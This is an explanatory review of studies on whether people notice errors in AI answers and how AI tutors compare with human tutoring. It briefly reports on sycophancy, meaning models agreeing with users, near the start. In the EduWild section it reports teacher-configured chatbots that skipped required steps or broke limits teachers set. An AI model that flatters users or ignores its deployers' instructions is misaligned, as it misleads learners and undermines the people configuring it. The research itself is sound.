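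Participants were also reading about other people's troubles. Someone who is upset and gets a reply that agrees with them may find it harder to see that the reply goes too far. Experiments on sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with their users) test this possibility more directly.

### What therapists notice

Therapists and laypeople preferred similar answers in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), although their preferences might be expected to differ if laypeople miss things that experts see. The researchers took 90 questions from a website where licensed therapists answer the public, and paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Then 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without being told that AI might have written some of them.

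Both groups rated the AI answers higher overall, and higher for clarity, support, respect and answering the question. The therapists also rated them as more acceptable professionally. But 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend AI for the kind of advice a client gets in therapy, and about three quarters of the public said they would rather get help from a human therapist.

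The therapists' answers may have been easy to beat because, like the doctors' replies in Shekar's medical experiment, they were posts on a public website and were much shorter than the AI answers. With only 23 therapists rating three questions each, the study also couldn't detect small differences between professional and lay judgment. The ratings measured how the answers came across, so they don't show which answers would have helped.

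Wang and colleagues asked for general impressions, whereas Chi's annotators looked for specific behaviors. On Soothe and Reframe, Chi's two annotators agreed well, while individual laypeople with a similar rubric did not. So training may help people describe consistently what an answer is doing more than it changes which answer they like. Training may also be part of why the therapists were reluctant to recommend AI. They often cited the risk of incorrect or harmful content, which three good answers would not rule out.

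### Programmers who could test the answers

Programmers have an advantage over the people in these studies because they can try an answer out. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, 2023) tested how much this helps. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked each answer and found errors in 52%.

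Twelve people with programming experience then assessed answers to a sample of eight questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a human. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. All ran code from at least one answer.

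The 12 participants still failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven said clear and comprehensive explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between how well participants knew a topic and how often they missed errors, but a study this small would detect only a very strong one.

The participants could tell that ChatGPT's answers were generally worse. They rated its answers 3.21 out of 5 for correctness and the human answers 4.41, and they preferred the human answer 65% of the time. But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases. Five of ChatGPT's eight answers (63%) were wrong, so there is no sign that participants chose ChatGPT mainly when it was right.

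Kabir and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether these programmers were good at finding errors or just suspicious. The programmers also don't count as non-experts here, since all had at least three years of programming experience.

The 52% error rate was measured on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and no longer applies. Coding assistants can now run a program and fix what fails before the user sees it, which probably removes many of the errors that a user could have found by running the code. The remaining errors are more likely to be in programs that run but do something other than what the user wanted. People with no training can now ask for whole programs, and although they can see whether a program runs, they can't read the code to find out what else it does.

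### Finding out that an answer was wrong

Detection rates were about 60% for faulty programming answers and for endorsement, while people rejected only 10% to 14% of low-accuracy answers in Shekar's medical experiments. This difference is weak evidence that medicine is harder to judge than code or distress, because the participants worked under different conditions. The programmers could test the answers, and Chi's participants had a list of things to look for and a majority vote to even out their mistakes. Shekar's participants read an answer and made up their minds, as most users do.

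The fields differ more clearly in whether users later find out that an answer was wrong, which would give them a chance to improve. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested how well people could tell AI-written texts from human ones. Those who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, but nobody with feedback was, presumably because feedback led people to drop bad rules of thumb. Although the experiment tested whether people could tell who wrote a text, not whether it was correct, someone who believes that legal jargon is a sign of good advice also needs to be proved wrong before they will stop believing it.

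Programmers get the fastest feedback, because code that crashes is obviously faulty. But most of the errors Kabir and colleagues found would not have caused a crash. Only 28% of the wrong answers contained faulty code, while 54% misunderstood the question. Of the code errors, 2% were syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running, and 48% were logic errors, which often don't. Participants also had to look for feedback, and they tended to miss errors they could find only by running the code or reading long documentation.

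In law, the error most like a program crashing is a citation to a case that doesn't exist, because anyone can discover it by looking the case up. John and colleagues asked 380 Indian law students how often they check the citations AI gives them. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The researchers think bad experiences may have made the first group more careful, but students who check more citations will also find more fakes. Confirming that a case exists also doesn't show whether the law has changed since.

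Users discover other legal mistakes only after acting on them, if at all. In the Reddit posts that Owens and colleagues studied, users reported good outcomes most often when their opponent had no lawyer and least often when the opponent had one. An opposing lawyer might well spot errors in AI advice, but lawyers also help their clients in many other ways. If the person with the fence put up plain timber as the council wanted, they would probably never find out that ChatGPT had been wrong.

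With emotional support, feedback could even be misleading. A reply that takes the user's side may feel good right away, whether or not it is right. If a chatbot agrees with a user that a friend doesn't respect them, the user may start treating the friend coldly, and the friend may respond in kind, which would seem to prove the chatbot right. Chi and colleagues did not follow users afterwards, so it isn't known how often this happens.

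## Do learners notice an AI tutor's mistakes?

Students can check a chatbot's answers more easily than patients or people with legal problems can, because the answers to their questions are usually in a textbook. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether learners do this when a chatbot tells them something false. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make certain factual errors about the material.

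The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site resembling an online course. They could ask the chatbot anything and had access to an online textbook and a search engine. A button under every reply let them report problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News press release from Li's university. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a control group that encountered none.

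Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the true catch rate could be higher than 15%. But it is unlikely to be much higher, because the errors made learners miss at least half of the problems they would otherwise have got right. The press release gives no false-alarm rate, so the 15% doesn't show how well learners could tell true replies from false ones.

The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that the groups of learners being compared were not formed entirely at random. Learners chose what to ask, so those who were struggling may have asked more and run into more errors, which would make the errors look more harmful than they were. Li and colleagues used statistical methods designed to estimate cause and effect in such data, and concluded that undetected errors did harm learning. The errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability.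 A learner who trusts a false explanation and then keeps getting problems wrong may well conclude that she is bad at statistics.

In surveys and interviews, some learners said they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This can work for an expert, but most false statements won't conflict with anything a beginner knows. If the chatbot repeats a misconception the beginner already holds, the reply will seem to confirm it. For example, a student who thinks that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance of no effect would see no need to check a reply that said the same.

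Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when a topic was new to them. Learners who had less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. But practice results suffered most among women and people who knew less about the subject beforehand. It's odd that these groups differ, since people who miss more errors should also be misled more often. Perhaps some groups noticed errors but were more hesitant to report them.

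Li suggests that teachers keep chatbots for later in a course, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. (The same group has since studied chatbot designs that might help, in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026).)

### Students who had taken the course

Students who knew the basics did much better in a survey reported in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). The 38 engineering students who completed it had all taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice questions with solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each consisting of a chosen option and a short reason. Without using AI themselves, students said whether each solution was correct and how confident they were.

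| Solution shown | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

Students rejected 70 of 76 wrong solutions (92%) and 16 of 76 right ones (21%). That gives a d′ of about 2.2, compared with about 0.5 for the laypeople who read medical answers in Shekar's main experiment. By these counts, the students were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, although Deutsch and Oca state the reverse in one passage. Most of the rejections of right solutions came from a single question, so they may reflect that question more than the students' general level of suspicion.

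Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often were worse at detecting errors (a correlation of −0.36). But their measure was how many of all four solutions each student judged correctly, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right solutions. Students accepted a wrong solution only six times, which is too few to show whether frequent AI users are more likely to accept one.

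The errors in this survey were real, unlike those in Li's chatbot. Deutsch and Oca had given GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions, 100 times each, and it got three of them wrong every time. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. The two wrong solutions in the survey came from questions where GPT-5.1 usually repeated the same mistake, so a student who asked again to check the answer would probably have got the same wrong one.

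Two differences probably explain much of the gap between Li's learners and these engineers. One is prior coursework, which meant the engineers could try to solve each question themselves and compare the result, while Li's learners were still learning the material as they went.

The other difference is that Deutsch and Oca asked whether each solution was correct. Asking this gives students a reason to suspect an error, and the engineers had no other task. Li's learners were told to report problems, but they had to notice them unprompted while trying to learn statistics. Most students who use a chatbot for homework are in a similar position, usually without a report button or a bonus.

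The two studies differ in both respects, so they can't show which matters more. The survey was also very small, with volunteers from one university judging only four solutions.

### Children who answered first

An experiment with younger pupils gives a better idea of how knowledge affects pupils' judgments, because the researchers asked all the pupils to judge every answer. For *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong* (2023), Helal, Holthaus and colleagues took a humanoid robot called Pepper to an English primary school, where it presented mathematics answers from GPT-3.5 to 77 pupils aged roughly 7 to 11.

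Each session had 20 questions, which the researchers chose so that about half of the robot's answers were faulty. Pupils first wrote down their own answer to each question. Pepper then gave its answer, and the pupils rated how correct it was by choosing one of five faces. If Pepper had been wrong, it apologized and read out the right answer.

The table leaves out answers that were only partly correct. A pupil counts as rejecting an answer if they gave it one of the two lowest ratings. The d′ values were calculated for this report from the study's counts.

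| Pupil's own answer | Robot's wrong answers rejected | Robot's right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 176 of 217 (81%) | 22 of 533 (4%) | 2.6 |
| Wrong | 156 of 243 (64%) | 108 of 248 (44%) | 0.5 |
| All pupils | 332 of 460 (72%) | 130 of 781 (17%) | 1.6 |

Helal and colleagues emphasize that pupils who had got a question right caught more of the robot's errors than pupils who had got it wrong. The two groups differed much more in how often they rejected the robot's right answers. Pupils who had got the question wrong rejected 44% of them, compared with 4% for pupils who had got it right.

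A simple explanation is that pupils compared the robot's answer with their own and were suspicious if the two differed. That works well for pupils who have solved the problem, but those who haven't will tend to reject right and wrong answers alike. Pupils did not always stick to their own answer, though, since they accepted the robot's in 101 of the 248 cases where it was right and they were wrong.

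Working out an answer before consulting a tutor makes errors easier to spot, but mainly for people who can already solve the problem. People usually ask a tutor about problems they can't solve. Pupils in that position (second row of the table) judged about as poorly as the readers of medical advice.

The comparison isn't perfect. Each pupil judged 20 answers, so pupils who are good at mathematics appear more often in the first row, and they may also be more attentive. The pupils sat in groups of up to 20 and could have picked up on each other's reactions. The robot also apologized and corrected itself after each mistake, so the pupils soon learned that it was often wrong. An ordinary chatbot doesn't usually do this.

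Older pupils were no better at judging the robot than younger ones, even though all the questions came from the youngest group's curriculum. Girls tended to be right more often than boys. Li's study found that errors harmed women more than men, but it measured the damage to people's practice results, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### Pupils who thought they knew

Feeling knowledgeable may not help the way knowledge does. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six science problems each and let them ask ChatGPT 3.5 as many questions as they liked. Pupils rated how well each reply helped them understand the problem. The researchers separately classified each reply as high-level if it was clear and explained how something works, or low-level if it was vague, circular or an isolated fact.

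Pupils rated 75.9% of the high-level replies and 71.4% of the low-level replies as useful. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Pupils who reported knowing more about a topic beforehand did worse on this measure, as did those with a more positive attitude to AI.

In Helal's experiment, pupils who knew the answer judged much better. Helal and colleagues checked whether pupils could solve the problem, while Abdelghani and colleagues asked how confident pupils were that they knew the topic. The results need not conflict, because a pupil who is wrongly confident has less reason to question a reply.

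The d′ probably understates how well the pupils judged the replies. Abdelghani and colleagues counted the middle of three options as rating a reply useful, even though it described the reply as general or incomplete and not fully helpful. The analysis therefore counted pupils as wrong when they accurately chose this option for a vague reply.

The pupils' lack of follow-up is stronger evidence of a problem. Only 14 of the 63 asked any follow-up questions, 22 in total. Even when pupils correctly rated a reply as unsatisfactory, they followed it up less than a third of the time. By the end, the average pupil had correctly explained about half of the problems in their own words, although ChatGPT could have helped with all of them if asked well.

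This study tested whether pupils recognize a poor explanation, a different task from spotting a false statement. A vague reply can be entirely true but give a pupil little to check, and a pupil who accepts it may stop asking questions before finding out what they have misunderstood.

### When the tutor misreads the learner's work

A tutor can also misjudge what a learner has done or what went wrong. These mistakes are harder to check than factual errors, because a textbook can explain what a loop is but can't tell a child whether the loop in her program is in the right place. Factual errors may also now be rare in some systems. The human tutors who supervised LearnLM counted them in only about 0.1% of its drafted messages.

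In the Scratch lessons that Jacobs and colleagues studied, the tutor could see the children's screens but still missed their errors 61.5% of the time. Before the lessons, one of the researchers had tested the same setup with typical beginners' mistakes, describing each one aloud at the start. In that test, the tutor missed the error in only 8 of 51 turns (15.7%).

Jacobs and colleagues can't say for certain why the tutor did so much worse with children. The children worked in a noisier room, and the tutor ran on a newer version of the model. The children's answers were also short, with a median of six words, and the most common was "yes". In one exchange, the tutor asked about the arrangement of some blocks, the child said yes, and the tutor wrongly confirmed that the blocks were nested correctly. A child who doesn't understand the question can't describe the error, so the tutor has to find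 it on the screen.

In 48 of 1,170 turns, the tutor also diagnosed an error that did not exist. In 82 of the 603 turns where there was an error to discuss, it pointed to the wrong place.

The AI tutor missed errors in 22 of the 23 children's sessions, and in the remaining one it diagnosed 11 errors that weren't there. But only seven children agreed that the tutor sometimes talked nonsense or made mistakes, while nine disagreed and the rest chose the middle option.

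The children may have sensed that something was wrong without attributing it to the tutor's mistakes. Twelve of them disagreed that the tutor had helped them understand their error, although 17 found its voice friendly and patient. In Scratch, children can also see for themselves when the cat fails to walk in a square. One child complained to someone nearby that the tutor had replied "that is great" when told that the program didn't work.

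Children corrected the tutor in 54 of their 1,216 spoken turns, though this includes complaints that it was going too fast. They could contradict it when it described something that plainly wasn't on the screen. Contradicting the tutor is harder when it misses an error, because the child usually thinks the work is right too. Li's learners said they checked only what conflicted with their own beliefs, and a child who did the same would never check in such a case.

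These figures probably overstate how many separate errors the tutor missed. If it overlooked one misplaced block for five turns, the researchers counted five misses. They also used a questionnaire after the lesson to measure what the children noticed, so some children may have noticed a mistake but forgotten it by then.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

A missed error in a Scratch program at least has visible effects, but in mathematics a pupil can misunderstand the method and still get the right answer. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a pupil working out (−8) − (−5). The pupil subtracts 5 from 8 to get 3, sees that the numbers are negative, and writes −3. This is correct, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3.

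A tutor that checks only the answer will tell this pupil that they are right, which confirms the faulty rule. The pupil expected that reply, so nothing seems odd, and they may not discover the mistake until a later problem exposes it.

To measure how often AI makes this mistake, Imran and Bulathwela used 20,964 answers from pupils on Eedi, a mathematics platform, each with a short explanation that experts had labeled. Only 343 answers (1.6%) combined a right answer with flawed reasoning, and 71% of those came from two of the 15 questions. In both questions, a common faulty method happens to give the right result for the numbers chosen.

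The researchers tested several models on 61 of these cases. T5, a small model trained on the platform's data, caught 57%. It was very good at recognizing wrong answers, but it seems to have taken a correct answer as evidence that the reasoning was sound. Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable Google model, caught 84% and wrongly flagged about 6% of sound explanations. A small Llama model caught as many as Gemini but wrongly flagged about 45% of sound explanations.

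Gemini's result depended heavily on its instructions, which included an explicit warning about right answers with flawed reasoning. With a prompt based on earlier research, it caught only 59%. A tutor without such a warning might miss many more.

Imran and Bulathwela estimate that, even with the warning, Gemini would raise about four false alarms for each misconception it found. Most of its flags would be wrong because misconceptions are so rare, just as most of a user's doubts about a very accurate AI would be wrong because it makes so few mistakes.

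In a second paper, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), the same researchers let models say that an explanation was too brief to judge. Google's Gemma 4, which can run on an ordinary computer, caught 84% of the flawed reasoning but raised about eight false alarms for each detection. The researchers suggest that the tutor follow up a suspicious explanation with a question, such as a similar problem where the faulty method would give a wrong answer. Answering it would do little harm to a pupil whose reasoning was sound. The researchers have generated such questions for seven cases but haven't yet tried them with pupils.

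### Feedback on language

Language learners may find it even harder to notice a wrong diagnosis, because the correction that comes with it can still be right. Suppose a learner of English writes "she go home yesterday." She may not know the word "went", she may not realize that the sentence needs the past tense, or she may have been thinking in the present tense and left the ending off "goes". "She went home yesterday" is a correct fix in all three cases, but if the tutor explains the wrong problem, the learner may practice something she already knew.

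*Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of diagnosis as one of six things that good language feedback requires. The others include judging whether a phrase suits the situation and choosing which errors to correct first. A learner might write a job application with no grammatical mistakes that still sounds far too casual, and a tutor that checks only grammar would tell her it was fine. Knight and colleagues argue that learners, and often teachers, will struggle to notice when feedback fails in these ways. That is plausible, but they did not test it on learners.

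*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 1,000 language-teaching tasks, from planning lessons to giving feedback. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 85.5%, followed by GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models generally did better at planning lessons and activities than at giving feedback or evaluating a learner's performance.

Edgell and colleagues also report that the top models scored only about 70% to 73% on hard tasks, but they defined a hard task as one where all three top models scored below 80%, which guaranteed a low average. The models' relative weakness at feedback is more informative, although each task allowed only one reply, and in practice a tutor could ask the learner what she meant before deciding what was wrong.

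An AI model scored the replies, using criteria that the researchers had asked teachers and other specialists to review. The specialists gave the same verdict on whether a reply met a criterion about 90% of the time, but agreement can be that high partly by chance when most verdicts are passes. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the specialists scored the sample answers that experts had written for the test, they found that those answers met only 81% of the criteria.

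Learners probably can't recognize good feedback if specialists disagree about what it looks like. But a learner who wrote "she go home yesterday" knows whether she had heard of the word "went". If she had, and the tutor's feedback is that she hadn't, she can tell that the feedback is wrong, even though she couldn't have corrected the sentence herself.

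## How does AI tutoring compare with human teaching?

An AI tutor that misses some of its pupils' errors could still teach well, because human teachers miss errors too. How it compares depends on the alternative, and researchers have compared AI tutors with a university class, human tutors in a chat window and written hints. They have also given AI to human tutors to see whether it improves their teaching.

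### What human tutors achieve

*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomized trials of human tutoring for schoolchildren. The tutors taught one pupil at a time or groups of up to eight, and about three quarters of the estimates concerned reading in elementary school. Across all the trials, tutoring raised test scores by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 66% of it.

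Some technology leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg and Sal Khan, have cited a much larger figure for tutoring. It comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), in which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom described gains of two standard deviations, or two sigma, enough to lift an average pupil above about 98% of the class. His evidence was a set of small studies by his doctoral students at the University of Chicago. Other researchers have since criticized those studies, and the average gain in the 265 trials is only about a fifth as large. An AI tutor could therefore fall far short of two sigma and still match a typical human tutor.

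The effects of tutoring also shrink as programs grow. Among American programs that used standardized tests, Kraft and colleagues estimate an average gain of 0.21 SD for those serving 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those serving 1,000 or more. Larger programs tend to have bigger groups and fewer sessions, and schools often carry them out less well. They may also reach more pupils who benefit less from tutoring.

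Part of the decline could come from measuring gains in standard deviations (SD). Small programs often pick pupils with similar scores, which lowers the SD. A 3-point gain is 0.3 SD if the SD is 10 points, but 0.2 SD if it is 15.

A school system that wants to offer AI tutoring to everyone should therefore compare it with the 0.16 SD effect of large human tutoring programs, not with 0.42. But most trials of AI tutors have been small, and the tutors' effects may also shrink when thousands of pupils use them.

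Loeb and Robinson, in *Tutoring*, a review of this research, conclude that the strongest evidence still favors tutoring by humans. The most effective programs have frequent sessions, often three or more a week, and let pupils keep the same tutor. Loeb and Robinson also point out that nearly all the pupils in many early trials actually turned up, whereas far fewer take up AI tutoring or tutoring they have to sign up for. (Both of them worked on two of the AI trials described below.)

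### Against a university class

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared an AI tutor with a Harvard physics class for life-science students. In the fall of 2023, 194 students took part. The class used active learning, in which students learn in groups with an instructor's guidance instead of listening to a lecture.

The trial used a crossover design and covered two lessons in consecutive weeks. In the first week, one group went to class while the other studied with the AI tutor at home, and in the second week they swapped. Because every student tried both methods, a difference in ability between the groups is unlikely to be mistaken for a difference between the methods.

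Students took a test before and after each lesson. They averaged 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The researchers' preliminary analysis found that students gained about twice as much from the AI lesson as from the class, which implies that they started at about 2.8 and gained 1.6 points with the AI and 0.8 in class. According to the published paper, students learned significantly more with the AI tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated.

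The comparison was with a strong class, which Miller described as already very well taught after many rounds of revision. But the AI tutor also relied heavily on these teachers' work. Kestin built it on OpenAI's GPT models, and the team wrote detailed instructions for each lesson so that it would behave like an experienced instructor. They refined the prompts in advance and used scaffolding, which means leading a student to the solution by graded hints. The tutor didn't have to decide what to teach or in what order. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain the same physics doesn't have the benefit of this preparation.

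Kestin and Miller think the AI lesson worked better because students could go at their own pace and get personal feedback. But a textbook or recorded lesson also lets students go at their own pace. The trial had no group that studied alone without AI, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

Each student had only one AI lesson, and the novelty may have made it more engaging. Tests on a single lesson also don't show how much students remembered by the end of the course. Kestin does not want AI tutors to replace classes. He and Miller suggest using them to introduce new material, which would free class time for harder problems and group work.

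### Against human tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial that compared LearnLM, Google's model, with human tutors on the Eedi platform. The tutors, 17 qualified teachers, worked with 74 of the pupils, aged 13 to 15, over seven weeks in 2025. The other 91 pupils got only written hints.

Whenever one of the 74 pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform opened a chat with a human tutor. The tutor either wrote alone or checked and edited LearnLM's drafts, which was decided at random. Pupils saw the same screen either way.

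| Pupils who then answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| That question or a later one in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

In the first row, both kinds of tutoring did much better than hints, but that test was easy. The pupils had just discussed the same question and knew that one of its four options was wrong, so they could have guessed right a third of the time. The last row is a better sign of learning, because pupils faced a new topic without help.

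LearnLM's lead in that row was 5.5 percentage points. Under the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), and a 93.6% probability that pupils did better with LearnLM. The trial is therefore good evidence that LearnLM with a human checking was not much worse than a human alone, and weaker evidence that it was better. The companies that make LearnLM and operate the platform ran the trial, and no independent team has repeated it.

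The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged or with only one or two characters altered, usually to remove or change an emoji. They most often edited messages for pace, because LearnLM would keep asking questions after pupils had lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain it. Without the tutors' edits, some of these pupils might have stopped paying attention, so the results may not hold for LearnLM on its own.

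LearnLM also had help diagnosing errors, because the platform supplied the wrong option the pupil had chosen and the misunderstanding behind it. In the Scratch lessons that Jacobs and colleagues studied, the AI tutor had to find the error itself and usually missed it. The LearnLM team acknowledges that its model benefited from mathematics questions with precise answers, and that the trial provides little evidence about subjects such as history or literature.

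The human tutors taught remotely by text chat, so they couldn't see a pupil's puzzled face or half-finished calculation, as a teacher sitting next to the pupil could. When the researchers asked what LearnLM was most useful for, 82% of the tutors chose supporting several pupils at once. If tutors were busy with several chats, LearnLM's drafts may have helped partly by saving them time.

Some features of the trial could have hidden an advantage for LearnLM. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned something about teaching from its messages. If they then used those ideas when tutoring alone, the gap between the two conditions would shrink. Each pupil could also get LearnLM in one session and a human in the next, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of working with the same kind of tutor for months.

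*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials in which 94 medical students learned from an AI tutor, 94 from a human expert and 93 from neither. One trial found no significant difference between students taught by the AI and those taught by an expert. In another, students taught by the AI performed better.

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies with 268 participants. Trainees who had AI tutoring got slightly higher ratings for technique than those taught by experts, but the reviewers have low certainty in this result. The AI group also reported more extraneous cognitive load, which is mental effort that goes into coping with the teaching instead of learning the skill. These studies suggest that AI can match an expert at coaching a narrow technical skill. They are weaker evidence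 about subjects where a tutor has to work out what a pupil is thinking.

### As help for human tutors

AI can also advise a tutor without talking to the pupil. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested such a system with 783 tutors at FEV Tutor, an American company that taught mathematics online. The tutors taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 at nine schools with many low-income families, according to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*. For two months in 2024, 388 randomly chosen tutors had access to the system and the other 395 did not.

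A tutor who wasn't sure what to say could press a button. The system then read the latest messages and suggested three replies, which the tutor could edit, replace or ignore. The researchers had based the suggestions on recordings of experienced teachers explaining their reasoning as they responded to pupils' mistakes.

Each session ended with an "exit ticket," a short test of the lesson's topic. The table shows how many pupils passed it.

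| Tutors | Without Tutor CoPilot | With access to it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |

Pupils of lower-rated tutors gained the most, and these tutors did about as well with the AI as better-rated tutors did without it. Tutors with the AI more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and gave generic praise less often, which may be why their pupils learned more.

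The figures include sessions in which tutors had access to the system but never used it. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by about 14 percentage points. The average gain across all sessions with access was 4 points, which implies that tutors used the system in only about 29% of them. The 14-point estimate assumes that access made no difference in the other sessions, which may not be quite true if tutors remembered earlier suggestions.

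Passing a test at the end of a lesson does not necessarily mean doing better at the end of the year. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that a full year with Tutor CoPilot would raise standardized test scores by 0.024 SD. That is about a seventh of the 0.16 SD that large tutoring programs achieve, but it would add to the benefit of tutoring itself. At about $20 per tutor per year, even this small gain could be worth paying for. Pupils' ratings of their sessions and tutors did not change noticeably.

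FEV Tutor had closed by January 2025, but J-PAL reports that other companies, including Eedi, have adapted the idea. The trial gives good evidence that AI can help weaker tutors. It didn't test whether pupils would have learned as much from the AI without a tutor.

### Against ordinary schooling

Where tutors are scarce, schools may be choosing between AI and no extra help. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study in Nigeria, compared generative AI with usual schooling, and the LearnLM team cites it among studies suggesting that AI can teach effectively. Such a comparison can show whether an AI program is worth adding. But if the AI sessions come on top of normal lessons, some of the benefit may come from the extra study time, and a human tutor might have used that time better or worse.

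AI does not always help students, even compared with having no tutor. The LearnLM team cites work by Bastani and colleagues, who found that AI without suitable safeguards can harm learning in high-school mathematics.

### Pupils who never logged on

The organizers of many of these trials made sure learners used the AI. The Harvard students had an AI lesson instead of a class, and Eedi opened a chat as soon as a pupil made a mistake. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when schools only provide a tool and set aside time for it.

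Trials in two American school districts tested an AI platform that teaches reading. District A offered it after school to grades 1 to 5, and District B during the school day to grades 1 to 3. Pupils were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some used the platform on their own, while others worked in small groups, each with a human helper.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
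| Pupils in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Pupils without a helper who ever used the platform | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Average use without a helper, minutes per week | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes per week with a helper | about 1 | about 4.4 |

The company that provides the platform says pupils usually start to benefit at about 30 minutes a week. The average pupil used it far less than that, with or without a helper. Pupils without a helper used it in only four or five weeks on average, although the programs lasted 14 to 31 weeks.

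The helpers talked with pupils, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but did not teach reading. They were after-school program staff in District A and middle-school students who were good at English in District B. Although their help took up about half of each session, their pupils spent more time on the platform than pupils who had the full 30 minutes for it, and read 71% to 80% more stories.

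Reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising because pupils got little extra practice. Having a helper increased use of the platform by about 22 minutes in District A and 98 minutes in District B over the whole program. Both groups had the AI, so the trials can't show whether the platform would work if pupils used it enough.

The pupils who used the AI tutor without a helper tended to be doing well already and were less likely to be receiving special education. A school that simply compared users with non-users could therefore overrate the tutor. Even a tutor that works well for its users may do little for a school if the pupils who most need help never log on.

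### Chatbots that teachers set up themselves

Few teachers have the time or technical help to build a tutor like the one at Harvard. Many instead write a page of instructions for an ordinary language model. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used these instructions to compare what teachers had asked for with what their chatbots did. It draws on 900 conversations between users and 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up. Most of the chatbots ran on recent Claude models and the rest on GPT models.

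| Problem | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step the teacher required | 53.8% |
| Gave too much information or too many questions at once | 37.1% |
| Did not explain its role at the start | 33.4% |
| Broke a limit the teacher had set | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Gave away the answer too early | 8.6% |

Skipped steps were more than five times as common as incorrect content. This matters because the steps are often what makes a chatbot a tutor. For example, a teacher might tell a chatbot to ask for a student's own attempt before explaining anything. If the chatbot explains straight away, everything it writes may be true, but the student loses the chance to try the problem. She also can't tell that a step is missing, because she hasn't seen the teacher's instructions.

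The 10.1% for incorrect content can't be compared directly with the 0.1% of LearnLM messages that had a factual error. Liu and colleagues counted conversations, which contain several messages each. Their chatbots also covered many subjects, while LearnLM worked only on mathematics questions for which it had been given the explanation.

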